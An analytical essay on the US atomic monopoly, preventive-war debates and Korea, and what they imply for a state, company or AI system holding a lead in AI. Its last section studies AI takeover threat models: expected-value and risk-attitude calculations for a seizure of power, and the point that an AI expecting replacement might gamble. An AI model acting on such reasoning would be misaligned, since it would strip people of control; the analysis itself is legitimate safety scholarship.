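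He reads NSC-68 as a plan to build up superior power and use it to push the Soviet Union back. *America's Cold Warrior* disputes part of this, arguing that the drafters did not call for a huge nuclear arsenal to frighten Moscow into submission. They did want Soviet influence to withdraw gradually, which was an ambitious aim but far short of preventive war, and they hoped to achieve it mainly through Western economic recovery, larger conventional forces and covert action.

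At least one proposal for an atomic ultimatum reached President Truman. In January 1951, with Chinese troops driving the Americans back in Korea, Stuart Symington, who now ran the board that planned for wartime mobilization, sent the National Security Council a paper called NSC 100. He wanted the United States to announce, while its atomic lead still mattered, that it would answer further Soviet aggression with atomic attacks on the Soviet Union. Truman wrote on his copy that it was "top secret malarkey".

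A year later, frustrated by the armistice talks, Truman drafted a similar threat himself. In a private note of 27 January 1952, he imagined giving Moscow ten days to help end the Korean War. If it refused, there would be all-out war, and he listed Soviet and Chinese cities that the United States would destroy, including Moscow and Leningrad. He never sent the note, and there is no sign that he showed it to his advisers. He may have written it only to vent his anger, but it shows that he could imagine issuing an ultimatum, even though he had called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

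Robert Jervis, who introduced the 2012 discussion, doubts Trachtenberg's general method of fitting scattered actions into a coherent strategy, because leaders often improvise and follow contradictory policies. Betts thinks Trachtenberg is a little too sympathetic to preventive war and pays too little attention to how it differs from preemption. Neither objection undermines Trachtenberg's evidence that officials often discussed preventive war, but that evidence does not show that a president adopted it.

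### The bomb in Korea

The Korean War tested a different kind of restraint, because the United States was already fighting and would not have had to start a war to use the bomb.

On the first evening of the crisis Truman asked the head of the air force, Hoyt Vandenberg, whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could, but only with atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union joined the war, and Dingman notes that nobody in the room objected. On 7 July the director of the CIA proposed asking the United Nations to approve use of the bomb. Truman declined to make such an open threat. Two days later the Joint Chiefs set aside a suggestion by their chairman, Omar Bradley, to make atomic weapons available to Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea.

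Dingman attributes the Chiefs' decision to their doubts about MacArthur's judgement, their wish to keep Europe the priority, and their reluctance to use the bomb where it might not be decisive. The North Korean army offered few targets as concentrated as a city. If the United States had dropped several bombs and the enemy had kept advancing, the weapon would have looked less frightening to Stalin.

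The government used the bomb for signalling instead. In July 1950 it sent B-29s to Britain again, as it had during the Berlin blockade. After China entered the war that autumn, Truman told reporters that using the bomb had always been under consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington in alarm. In April 1951 Truman went further and transferred nine complete bombs to the air force, which sent bombers to the Pacific but did not use the bombs.

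Eisenhower was more willing to consider atomic weapons in Korea. In May 1953 his National Security Council adopted plans to widen the war, including with atomic weapons, if the armistice talks failed. The two sides signed an armistice in July. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, later said he had sent China an "unmistakable warning" and that it had probably worked. Dingman calls this claim "doubly deceptive", partly because it drew attention away from two and a half years of atomic diplomacy under Truman. Stalin's death in March 1953 is another plausible reason for the settlement.

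The idea of a nuclear taboo fits Korea better than it fits the war plans of the 1940s, since two presidents fought a bloody war for three years without using their most powerful weapon. But the calm discussion on the first evening suggests that the taboo was still weak. There were also good military reasons not to use the bomb.

### Eisenhower and future generations

The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device on 12 August 1953. Four weeks later Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that a permanent arms race would require the United States to be ready at every moment to inflict more damage than an enemy could hope to inflict on it. He feared that if the cost kept rising, it would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. The government would then have to consider whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war" at the best moment it could choose.

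Eisenhower was asking about a hypothetical future, in a memorandum that also discussed how to reduce tension, so his question was far from a proposal. But he had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and knew what such a war would involve. Unlike Russell, who mainly feared the deaths in a later nuclear war, Eisenhower feared that decades of preparing for one would destroy American democracy.

In October he approved a new security policy, NSC 162/2, which instructed the armed forces and the rest of the National Security Council to consider nuclear weapons in a war "as available for use as other munitions". Churchill was prime minister again, and at a meeting in Bermuda that December he and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, warned that an instant atomic response to an attack could be "morally repellant to most of the world", according to a memorandum by Dulles (1953).

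The idea of attacking first came back in 1954, when a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing about a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this went against the country's founding principles. In June Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, without a government or communications. In August he told reporters that he would not even listen to anyone who seriously proposed a preventive war, though he had been more open to the question in private.

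The government then made the rejection formal. In a draft for a meeting on 21 December, the planning board of the National Security Council (1954) wrote that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war". Eisenhower approved the final policy in January 1955. In another report later in the decade, the National Security Council called preventive war unacceptable to both the United States and its major allies.

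The ban did not cover preemption. Stephen Schuker, another reviewer in the 2012 discussion, writes that NATO's strategists in the mid-1950s embraced a nuclear first strike as the best way to defend Europe. They planned to strike when a Soviet attack was coming, and American leaders seem to have taken the distinction between preemption and preventive war seriously.

### What the later years reveal about the earlier ones

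These later years are strong evidence against the idea that the United States held back from 1945 to 1949 only because it had too few bombs. In 1952 it had 841, 60 times as many as in 1947, and its policy on starting a war had not changed. A new president from the other party, who was more comfortable with nuclear weapons, kept the same policy.

We cannot tell from the years 1950 to 1954 whether morality would have restrained the United States if a preventive war had carried little risk. War would have risked heavy losses throughout, though the reasons changed. In 1950 there was almost no danger of an atomic attack on America, but Strategic Air Command could not yet carry out its war plan. By 1954 it had a powerful force, but the Soviet Union had perhaps 150 bombs. During all these years, the Soviet army could still have invaded western Europe.

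Debs and Monteiro's explanation, that war would have been worse than living with a Soviet bomb, therefore still fits the evidence. So does the explanation based on American ideas about striking first. Eisenhower's policy supports the second, since he treated nuclear weapons as ordinary munitions once a war had begun but would not start one. A strong taboo on the bomb would have ruled out its use in either case. But his question about the ruins between the Elbe and Vladivostok was practical, and a president with only practical concerns could also have decided not to start a war.

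### Did superiority make presidents more confident?

Scholars still disagree about how much a larger arsenal helps in a crisis. Matthew Kroenig's *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) argues that a country with nuclear superiority can run greater risks because it would suffer less in a war. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press also argue that competing for nuclear advantage is rational. Preble and Ruiz's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects this view after examining crises from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 onwards. It concludes that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions found superiority irrelevant at best, and at worst a source of dangerous pressure. It argues that a country needs enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, and that building more adds no security.

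Preble and Ruiz's argument applies only partly to the early 1950s. The Soviet Union could not yet count on being able to retaliate against America, so the United States had a kind of superiority it had lost by 1962. They also limit their discussion of deterrence to attacks on a country's own territory, whereas Truman and Eisenhower were mostly trying to protect allies.

Even so, neither president behaved as if he could dictate terms. Truman had roughly 17 times as many bombs as Stalin in 1952, yet he kept his ultimatum to a private note. Kroenig's side can cite Trachtenberg's finding that American officials became bolder once rearmament had improved their position. The better military balance seems to have made American leaders more willing to threaten escalation in Korea, but it did not convince them that they could fight the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses.

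## What does the episode imply for a state or company that leads in AI?

The monopoly years are weak evidence that a state with a large lead in AI would restrain itself, because the United States held back when a war would have done great harm to it and its allies. Several of the obstacles the United States faced would be smaller for an AI leader. But America's main rivals now have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, which the Soviet Union lacked in the 1940s. As long as they keep such weapons, a lead in AI probably won't let anyone conquer them, though fear of such a conquest could still start a war.

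### How people use the case

Some people find the episode reassuring. *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb* (2026), a blog post, quotes Elon Musk calling it "almost unprecedented" that the United States helped to rebuild Europe and Japan after the war. The post applies this to AI, which it predicts will give a handful of people far more power than the bomb gave Truman. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made a more careful version of the argument in an interview. According to a summary of it, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, ethical, political and normative constraints kept the United States from using its monopoly to conquer the world.

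Musk's example has little to do with how a leader treats a rival, because the United States rebuilt Germany and Japan after defeating and occupying them, and it sent aid to western Europe partly to keep the region out of Soviet hands. The ethical constraints in the interview summary were real, but the United States was also constrained by the prospect of losing western Europe within months. Nobody has seen how a government behaves when it has the ethical constraints without the military ones.

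Others think the United States missed a chance to use its lead. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive strategic advantage and that a two-year lead would not have been. He compared the cost per death of atomic and conventional bombing. If we charge the whole $2 billion of the Manhattan Project to the two bombs dropped on Japan, and count about 100,000 deaths for each, the cost was roughly $10,000 per death, about the same as for conventional firebombing. Christiano estimated that by 1950 atomic bombing was ten times cheaper.

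One reader asked how much the United States had lost by ignoring John von Neumann's advice to attack. Others answered that it had too few bombs and that its bombers were too slow. Christiano had asked for corrections from people who knew the history better, and the stockpile figures support these critics, since the United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946. Even a weapon that kills at low cost may not make a government surrender.

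Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead in AI is valuable but easily lost. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states, and thinks a lead of months might be enough if progress is very fast. He compares a lead of one to three years with the advantage that let the American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a hundred hours of ground fighting in 1991. He warns that China could erase the lead by stealing American models. He wants an alliance of democracies to stay ahead and enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he says the United States did with nuclear weapons.

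The nuclear precedent does not support him well. The United States proposed worldwide control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan while it had a monopoly, but the plan was never adopted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, after the Soviet Union had built a large arsenal and had its own reasons to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The comparison with Iraq is also misleading, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

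### How long is the present lead?

At the end of 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind. The true gap is uncertain because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

The American lead in computing capacity looks larger. China has plenty of energy, but the Chinese company Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia.

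A lead of months in AI models is much shorter than the four-year nuclear monopoly. The lead in computing is more like the one that the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge gave the United States, because a rival can copy an idea much faster than it can build an industry. The lead in computing could also widen the lead in models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that better AI may speed up the development of the next AI, so that a small initial lead becomes a large one.

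### The old obstacles

| Obstacle | In 1945–49 | For a state leading in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce weapons | 9 bombs in 1946, 170 in 1949 | Smaller for software, similar for anything a factory has to build |
| A vulnerable ally | The Soviet army could overrun western Europe | Similar, with Taiwan and South Korea at risk |
| Poor intelligence | Planners could not find the Soviet atomic plants | Smaller for data centres, still large for nuclear weapons |
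| Domestic politics | Congress, an election and a habit of not striking first | Smaller, above all for covert attacks |
| An uncertain deadline | The CIA expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 | Reversed: the leader expects to have little time |
| Imitation | Four years, with a stolen design | Faster if a thief gets the finished model |
| Retaliation | No Soviet atomic bomb until August 1949 | Much larger |

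Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so a state that had one very good AI hacker could soon have thousands. But each running copy needs chips, and most weapons are not software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a human. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that an AGI might design a brilliant swarm of drones, but people would still have to set up factories and production lines and settle thousands of small disagreements along the way. In 1946 American engineers knew how to make an atomic bomb, but they made only seven. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories, which would shorten the delay but not remove it, because the first robots would still have to be built without them.

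America's vulnerable allies are now in Asia rather than Europe. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, and that Seoul is within range of a conventional barrage from North Korea. If the United States used AI to attack China, it would have to expect retaliation against Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. That retaliation could destroy some of the chip production that the American lead in AI depends on.

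Domestic politics would probably restrain a president less than it restrained Truman. Patell and Guest list air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 that presidents ordered without asking Congress first. A bill introduced in 2014 would have made presidents consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by software or autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. If a president calls it a covert action, the law in some circumstances allows him to tell only eight members of Congress.

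The habit of not starting wars might also weaken. In 1947 a government board had already proposed calling a first strike "retaliation". Officials who would refuse to burn seventy cities might agree to disable a rival's computers without considering it a war. Truman needed technicians to assemble his bombs and crews to drop them, and any of them could have refused. A leader with AI would need fewer people to cooperate. Fearon cites research on coups in which a head of state or a company executive commands a workforce of AI systems loyal only to him.

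In 1948 an American official who wanted a war had good reason to wait. An official who believes that the American lead in AI is only a few months long would expect to lose it by waiting, unless it was growing, and so would be more tempted to act early. That official would also have little time to find out whether the advantage was real. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the same volume, considers this period of ambiguity the most dangerous one and suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that racing is itself the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety.

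Theft would help a follower in AI more than it helped Stalin. Klaus Fuchs could send Moscow a description of a bomb but not the plutonium to make one. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has stolen the finished model. The thief still needs chips to run it, so the supply of chips limits an imitator much as the supply of uranium and plutonium once did.

### Rivals that can already strike back

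Russia and China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, a second-strike capability that the Soviet Union lacked in 1949. According to an article in Lawfare, writers on AGI and war generally leave out nuclear deterrence, although it is the main reason a much stronger country cannot simply invade a nuclear-armed one.

In the full 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani lists three ways to take this capability away. A state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever is left.

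Finding all the weapons is very hard. Submarines patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Submarines are also so quiet, Winter-Levy says, that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for faint wakes on the surface. But a navy can jam these sensors or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed a single submarine could lose dozens of cities.

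A calculation shows how much certainty an attack would need. Suppose that a country has 110 submarines and mobile launchers, and that each attack on one succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all of them is

*p*^110

where *p* is the chance of destroying any one of them. If *p* is 99 percent, the attacker gets all of them only about one time in three. If *p* is 99.9 percent, the chance is about 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten risk of nuclear retaliation. The failures would not really be independent, since a flaw in one sensor network could spoil every attack, or good data could make every attack succeed.

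Fearon adds that nobody could know in advance whether *p* was 99 percent or 80 percent. Engineers can test a missile or a radar, but they cannot rehearse a surprise attack on the whole arsenal of a country that is trying to hide it. An AI system could simulate one, but only with assumptions that nobody had checked against a real case, and a president who relied on the result would be risking American cities.

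Cutting a rival's communications would work only for a time, so the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The rival could also protect its nuclear command systems by keeping them off outside networks and using printed codes. Missile defence would not stop bombs delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean. A desperate government could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities beforehand, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

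Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. The United States has not been able to make it give them up. On this view, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country capture the capital of a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear powers could still fight over smaller stakes, and the side willing to run the greater risk would have an advantage. AI could also help an army take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh.

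### The case that AI will remove the second strike

Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines, that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, explains why the usual countermeasures might fail. In the past, technology advanced slowly enough that a threatened state could protect its forces in time. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. The post expects AI to produce jumps of that size by automating military research.

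*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, also takes such a jump seriously. It says the only country with superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs", as quoted in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

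These writers disagree with Fearon mostly about speed. Many of the defences he describes are old and fairly cheap. A government can put them in place without any advanced AI of its own, so it does not have to keep up with the leader's research, though it does have to see the danger in time. After designing new sensors and drones, the leader would still have to manufacture them in huge numbers, spread them through the oceans and a hostile country without anyone noticing, and persuade its own generals that they worked. A lead of a few months leaves very little time to do all this.

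Fearon's argument is therefore stronger for a lead of today's size. It is weaker if AI and robots can do decades of industrial work in a year or two. It also cannot rule out inventions that nobody has thought of, and Fearon concedes that an AI able to control the minds of enemy officers would change the conclusion.

### Might the rival attack first?

In the 1940s people asked whether the United States would attack the Soviet Union to stop it catching up, but writers on AI worry at least as much that a country that is behind will attack the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that great powers would sabotage any rival project that came close to getting superintelligence first, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks on data centres, as Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, and go as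 far as bombing them or their power supply. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against its critics.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, is one of those critics. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe. He also argues that spies could not reliably tell how close the other side was, and that no clear threshold would justify a war. Both governments might end up watching each other for signs of a breakthrough, ready to attack on a false alarm.

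The record of American intelligence before 1949 supports Mazarr's point that a rival's progress is hard to judge. The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet test was off by almost four years, even though the Soviet project needed reactors and tons of uranium. Progress in an AI project may be harder to detect, because it can come from a better training method that one researcher can keep in their head.

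We cannot tell from Stalin's behaviour whether a rival would attack the leader in AI. He responded to the American monopoly by stealing the bomb's design and building his own as fast as he could, and he did not try to destroy the plants at Hanford or Oak Ridge. But his bombers could have reached those plants only on one-way flights, if at all, whereas China could reach American data centres with missiles or hackers.

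Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for what the rival fears, which is that the leader will use AI to end its existence as an independent state. Roughly, the rival has reason to attack if

chance of being trampled × harm from being trampled > cost of a war

This assumes that the attack would work. The rival's estimate of its chance of being trampled depends on whether such an advantage is possible, whether the leader will get it, and whether the leader would use it. Suppose that Chinese leaders put these chances at 30, 50 and 40 percent, which multiply to 6 percent. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as a war, the threshold for attacking is 10 percent, so they wait. If they become certain that the United States is about to gain the advantage, their estimate rises to 40 percent, and an attack looks better than waiting. American reassurance would then have to bring the estimate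 below 10 percent, which would be hard to do with a promise.

### Why past restraint may not reassure a rival

An American diplomat might tell Beijing that the United States once had a nuclear monopoly and did not abuse it. Patell and Guest describe two problems with this kind of reassurance.

One difficulty, called the power-shift problem, is that a state's behavior while others can hurt it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Truman's government had good reason to fear a war, so Chinese leaders could accept that Truman behaved well and still conclude that a president with nothing to fear might not.

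The type-shift problem is that aims change when the people in charge change. Truman dreaded using the bomb again, while Eisenhower was more willing to treat it like other munitions, and a president who thought like General Leslie Groves might have attacked. Power may also change the person who holds it, and no official has ever had as much power as a decisive advantage in AI would give.

Stalin's view is the best evidence that such restraint does not reassure a rival. After four years without an American attack, he still thought the United States might have attacked if the Soviet Union had tested its bomb later.

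In an appendix, Patell and Guest use a simple game to show why gestures that require a sacrifice may not help either. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival cannot tell which. The rival may attack early, which leaves each side worse off by *c*. If it doesn't, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it is worth *V* to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one.

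Suppose that the leader can prevent the attack by giving up something worth *m* in advance, for instance by scrapping valuable weapons. A restrained leader will give up as much as *c*, the losses it would suffer in the war. An aggressive leader will give up as much as *V* + *c*, because it also gets to dominate the world afterwards, which it values at *V*. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, the limits are 20 and 120. An aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the sacrifice doesn't show that a leader is restrained.

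A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word works better, because it changes what an aggressive leader wants to do. But the penalty has to be at least as large as *V*, which is 100 in the example, and ordinary penalties are far smaller. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, and other governments have little leverage over a country that no longer needs them.

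### What a leader could do about it

Patell and Guest propose modest measures for the near future. The United States could appoint officials with a record of caution, require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and let more members of Congress see secret weapons programmes that come out of AI research. It could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough but hope that several together might be.

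Their bolder proposals would make it harder for the United States to break its word:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields.** Engineers would build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, or that shut down if they cross a border.
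- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would set off a mechanism that disables important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres.

All of these are hard to verify. A rival would have to inspect the AI systems it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. It would also have to trust that a harmless model would not help build a dangerous successor. An active shield would have to recognize an attack correctly even if its owner tried to fool it into firing or its enemy tried to fool it into holding back. A chip escrow might fail because a sufficiently powerful United States could take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

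No government is likely to accept such limits soon, as Patell and Guest admit. They are more hopeful if rivals remain unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, because a small increase in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack. In the 6 percent example, there is already a margin of safety, and a modest improvement in the rival's view of American intentions would widen it. The assurance also needs to last only until the rival catches up.

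Some proposals from RAND depend less on trust. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr similarly recommends dispersed and hardened data centres, better intelligence and a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI projects.

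Resilience works even if the other side is lying. A rival has less reason to attack data centres if the attack would probably fail. But the same protection would make it safer for a leader with bad intentions to press ahead, so a rival might see it as a threat, as Russia has seen American missile defence. Resilience is most stabilizing when both sides have it, which gives the leader a reason to tolerate, or even welcome, some of its rival's defences.

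### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Mazarr doubts that there will be an AI monopoly. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so neither country will face a single moment of total disadvantage. He also expects many advances to take years to turn into products or weapons. If he is right, the monopoly of 1945 is a poor model, because one test in New Mexico separated the country with atomic bombs from all the others. He could be wrong about the pace, but the present lead of months fits his view better than it fits a monopoly.

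AI is also harder for outsiders to monitor than nuclear technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, write that nuclear technology has visible plants in a narrow industry, while civilian and military AI are often the same technology. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would therefore see many of a country's military and economic secrets. Stalin objected to foreign inspectors for much the same reason, even though only a few industries were involved.

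Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes the comparison because the harm comes about differently. A president who launches nuclear weapons kills people directly, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model that some users later use for hacking or making biological weapons. Fearon likewise expects the spread of such weapons to individuals and small groups to be a bigger problem than conquest by a great power. The history of the monopoly offers little guidance on that danger, since no private person could have built an atomic bomb in 1948.

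These criticisms limit what the case can teach about AI in general, but they matter less for the narrower question of whether a government would use a large military lead and what would stop it.

### Companies

No company in the nuclear case was in the position of Anthropic or OpenAI. Private firms built and ran much of the Manhattan Project, but the government owned the bombs, and from 1948 it was settled policy that only the president could decide to use them. Gibbons sees one useful parallel in the danger of leaving enormous decisions to a single person, though a president, unlike the head of a company, answers to voters.

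a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from an investment firm, imagines a company called McBombalds that invents the bomb and keeps an arsenal of its own. Its executives assure the government that they can be trusted. The essay has Anthropic in mind, which it describes as reluctant to give the government the access it wants, and it admits that the right response is not obvious. The case of Truman suggests that a government would not leave such an arsenal in private hands for long. He refused even to let his own armed forces have custody of the bombs.

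A company may not be able to stay out of the rivalry between states. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's victories at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. The Pentagon has since awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that promised never to help conquer anyone would have to convince the Chinese government that the US government could not overrule it.

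Companies can also show restraint by building more slowly. But if only one company postpones training its next model, the others can keep going, so the delay may do little to hold back dangerous capabilities.

In 1946 no other country could build an atomic bomb, so the United States alone determined how many existed. An AI company with close competitors has no such control, and its restraint mostly changes who develops a given capability first. A delay may still be worthwhile if it prevents a theft or an accident at the company. Like any sacrifice made in advance, though, it is weak evidence of good intentions, because a company that planned to abuse a later lead could make it too.

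A longer lead would give a company or a country more room to be careful. Aschenbrenner gives this as a reason to keep China well behind. With a two-year lead, he argues, the United States could spend six months on safety and still be ahead, but with a two-month lead it could not. But a rival cannot know that the leader will spend the time on safety. If every leading developer delayed, with some means of checking that they had, this would slow dangerous capabilities more than if one company delayed, and no one would need to be far ahead.

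## Would an AI system with such a lead hold back for the same reasons?

An AI system with a decisive lead would probably have fewer reasons to hold back than the United States had. The Truman administration expected the losses from a war to outweigh the gains, and its officials were in the habit of not starting wars. An AI with such a lead might lose almost nothing by taking over, and it would have a rule against doing so only if its developers had managed to train one into it. Today's models sometimes work around the limits set for them. When they behave well, they do so while weak and closely watched, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what a dominant system would do.

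Nick Bostrom makes the main argument in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. He calls the nuclear monopoly only a "vaguely analogous" case, and says that the United States may have had a decisive advantage or been in a position to get one. He then asks whether each of the things that restrain human organizations would also restrain a superintelligent AI. He concludes, in Grace's summary, that the AI would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a singleton. This part of the book argues only that less would stand in an AI's way if it wanted power, not that it would want power.

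### Betting everything

People and governments rarely bet everything they have. Bostrom's example is a state that will not risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of becoming ten times as large. The usual explanation is diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit of wealth or land is worth less to its owner than the last.

Suppose that an agent can stake all its holdings on a bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling them and a 40 percent chance of losing them. If its utility is linear, so that twice as much is exactly twice as good, the bet is worth

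0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

times what it has now, and it accepts. If its utility is logarithmic, every doubling is worth the same amount, and losing everything is infinitely bad. It refuses, and would refuse even with a 99 percent chance of winning. It would take the original odds only if it stood to lose less than about 65 percent of its holdings.

An agent with linear utility that takes this bet ten times in a row multiplies its expected holdings by six, but has only a 0.6 percent chance of having anything left. Governments that gambled like this would not last long, which is probably one reason most are cautious. An AI system has not gone through this kind of selection, and its attitude to risk depends on how people train it. One reader of Grace's post thought that the United States would have refused an even chance of world dominance or destruction, and that an AI without risk aversion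 or moral rules might accept it because the prize is so large.

Risk aversion also restrains an agent less when it has little to lose. In the next table, a successful takeover gives the agent the whole world, and a failed one leaves it with a tenth of what it had.

| Share of the world it already holds | Chance of success needed, linear utility | Chance of success needed, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
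| 50% | 47% | 77% |
| 10% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 33% |

The United States in 1948 was rich and secure, so it had a lot to lose. An AI that owns nothing and expects its developers to replace it would be at the bottom of the table or below it, so it might gamble even if it disliked risk as much as Truman did.

### Rules that override the calculation

Many people do not try to get the best expected result. Suppose leaving things as they are is certain to be worth 80, while a takeover attempt has a 60 percent chance of being worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing. The attempt has an expected value of 120, so an agent that maximizes expected value makes it. A satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, leaves things as they are if 80 meets its standard. An agent with a firm rule against seizing power does not make the attempt, whatever its expected value.

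Bostrom adds that people often act out an identity or a role instead of pursuing a goal. This fits Truman's officials fairly well, since two major policy reviews took place without anyone raising the option of starting a war. An AI need not have any rule or role of this kind.

For this reason, pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes redefining the term. Bostrom separates having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. On pimpale's definition, an actor has one only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. A germ that killed 99 percent of humanity might then give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. By the same test, a lead that was not decisive for an American president could be decisive for an AI. This definition helps in comparing actors, but it obscures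 the question of restraint, because a power that an actor would never use no longer counts as a decisive advantage.

### Conspirators who cannot trust each other

When a group seizes power, some of its members may later shut out the others. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, of whom sixty could take control and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the last fifteen. Since nobody can be sure of ending up among the twenty, all hundred have a reason to keep to the existing rules. A single AI would not face this problem, and it would have no resentful employees for a rival to bribe.

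This explains little about the years from 1945 to 1949, because no plan for a preventive war got far enough for its supporters to quarrel over the results. The president's dependence on aircrews, Congress and the British government mattered more. An AI that could run its own weapons would be free of most of that dependence too.

Bostrom's argument assumes that the AI is one agent with one set of goals. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of the world without any strategic advantage, because different people might be using them for different purposes. Most technologies spread this way. Bostrom's argument applies fully only if the copies share a goal and can coordinate.

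### A takeover that costs almost nothing

The losses a war would bring restrained the United States more than anything else on Bostrom's list. Eisenhower later said of a war with the Soviet Union, as pimpale quotes him, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

With a large enough lead, these drawbacks could disappear. Bostrom imagines a country that can safely disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone or damaging anything. It might even use extremely effective propaganda to persuade the other countries' people to give up their weapons. Bostrom contrasts this with the bombing of Soviet cities, as does *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's short retelling of the chapter.

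Bostrom doubts that there would be a good moral objection if the country then set up a fair and effective world government. But people could reasonably object to losing control of their future without their consent, even if nobody was hurt. An AI would act on that objection only if it cared about people's consent as well as their welfare.

A takeover this easy would require a far larger lead than anyone has now. Hidden submarines and slow factories would hinder an AI as much as they would a state.

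### Would modest goals keep an AI in check?

Even an AI that wants something limited might have a use for the whole world. *Superintelligence 12*, a later post in the same reading group, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always gain a little by becoming more certain that there are ten.

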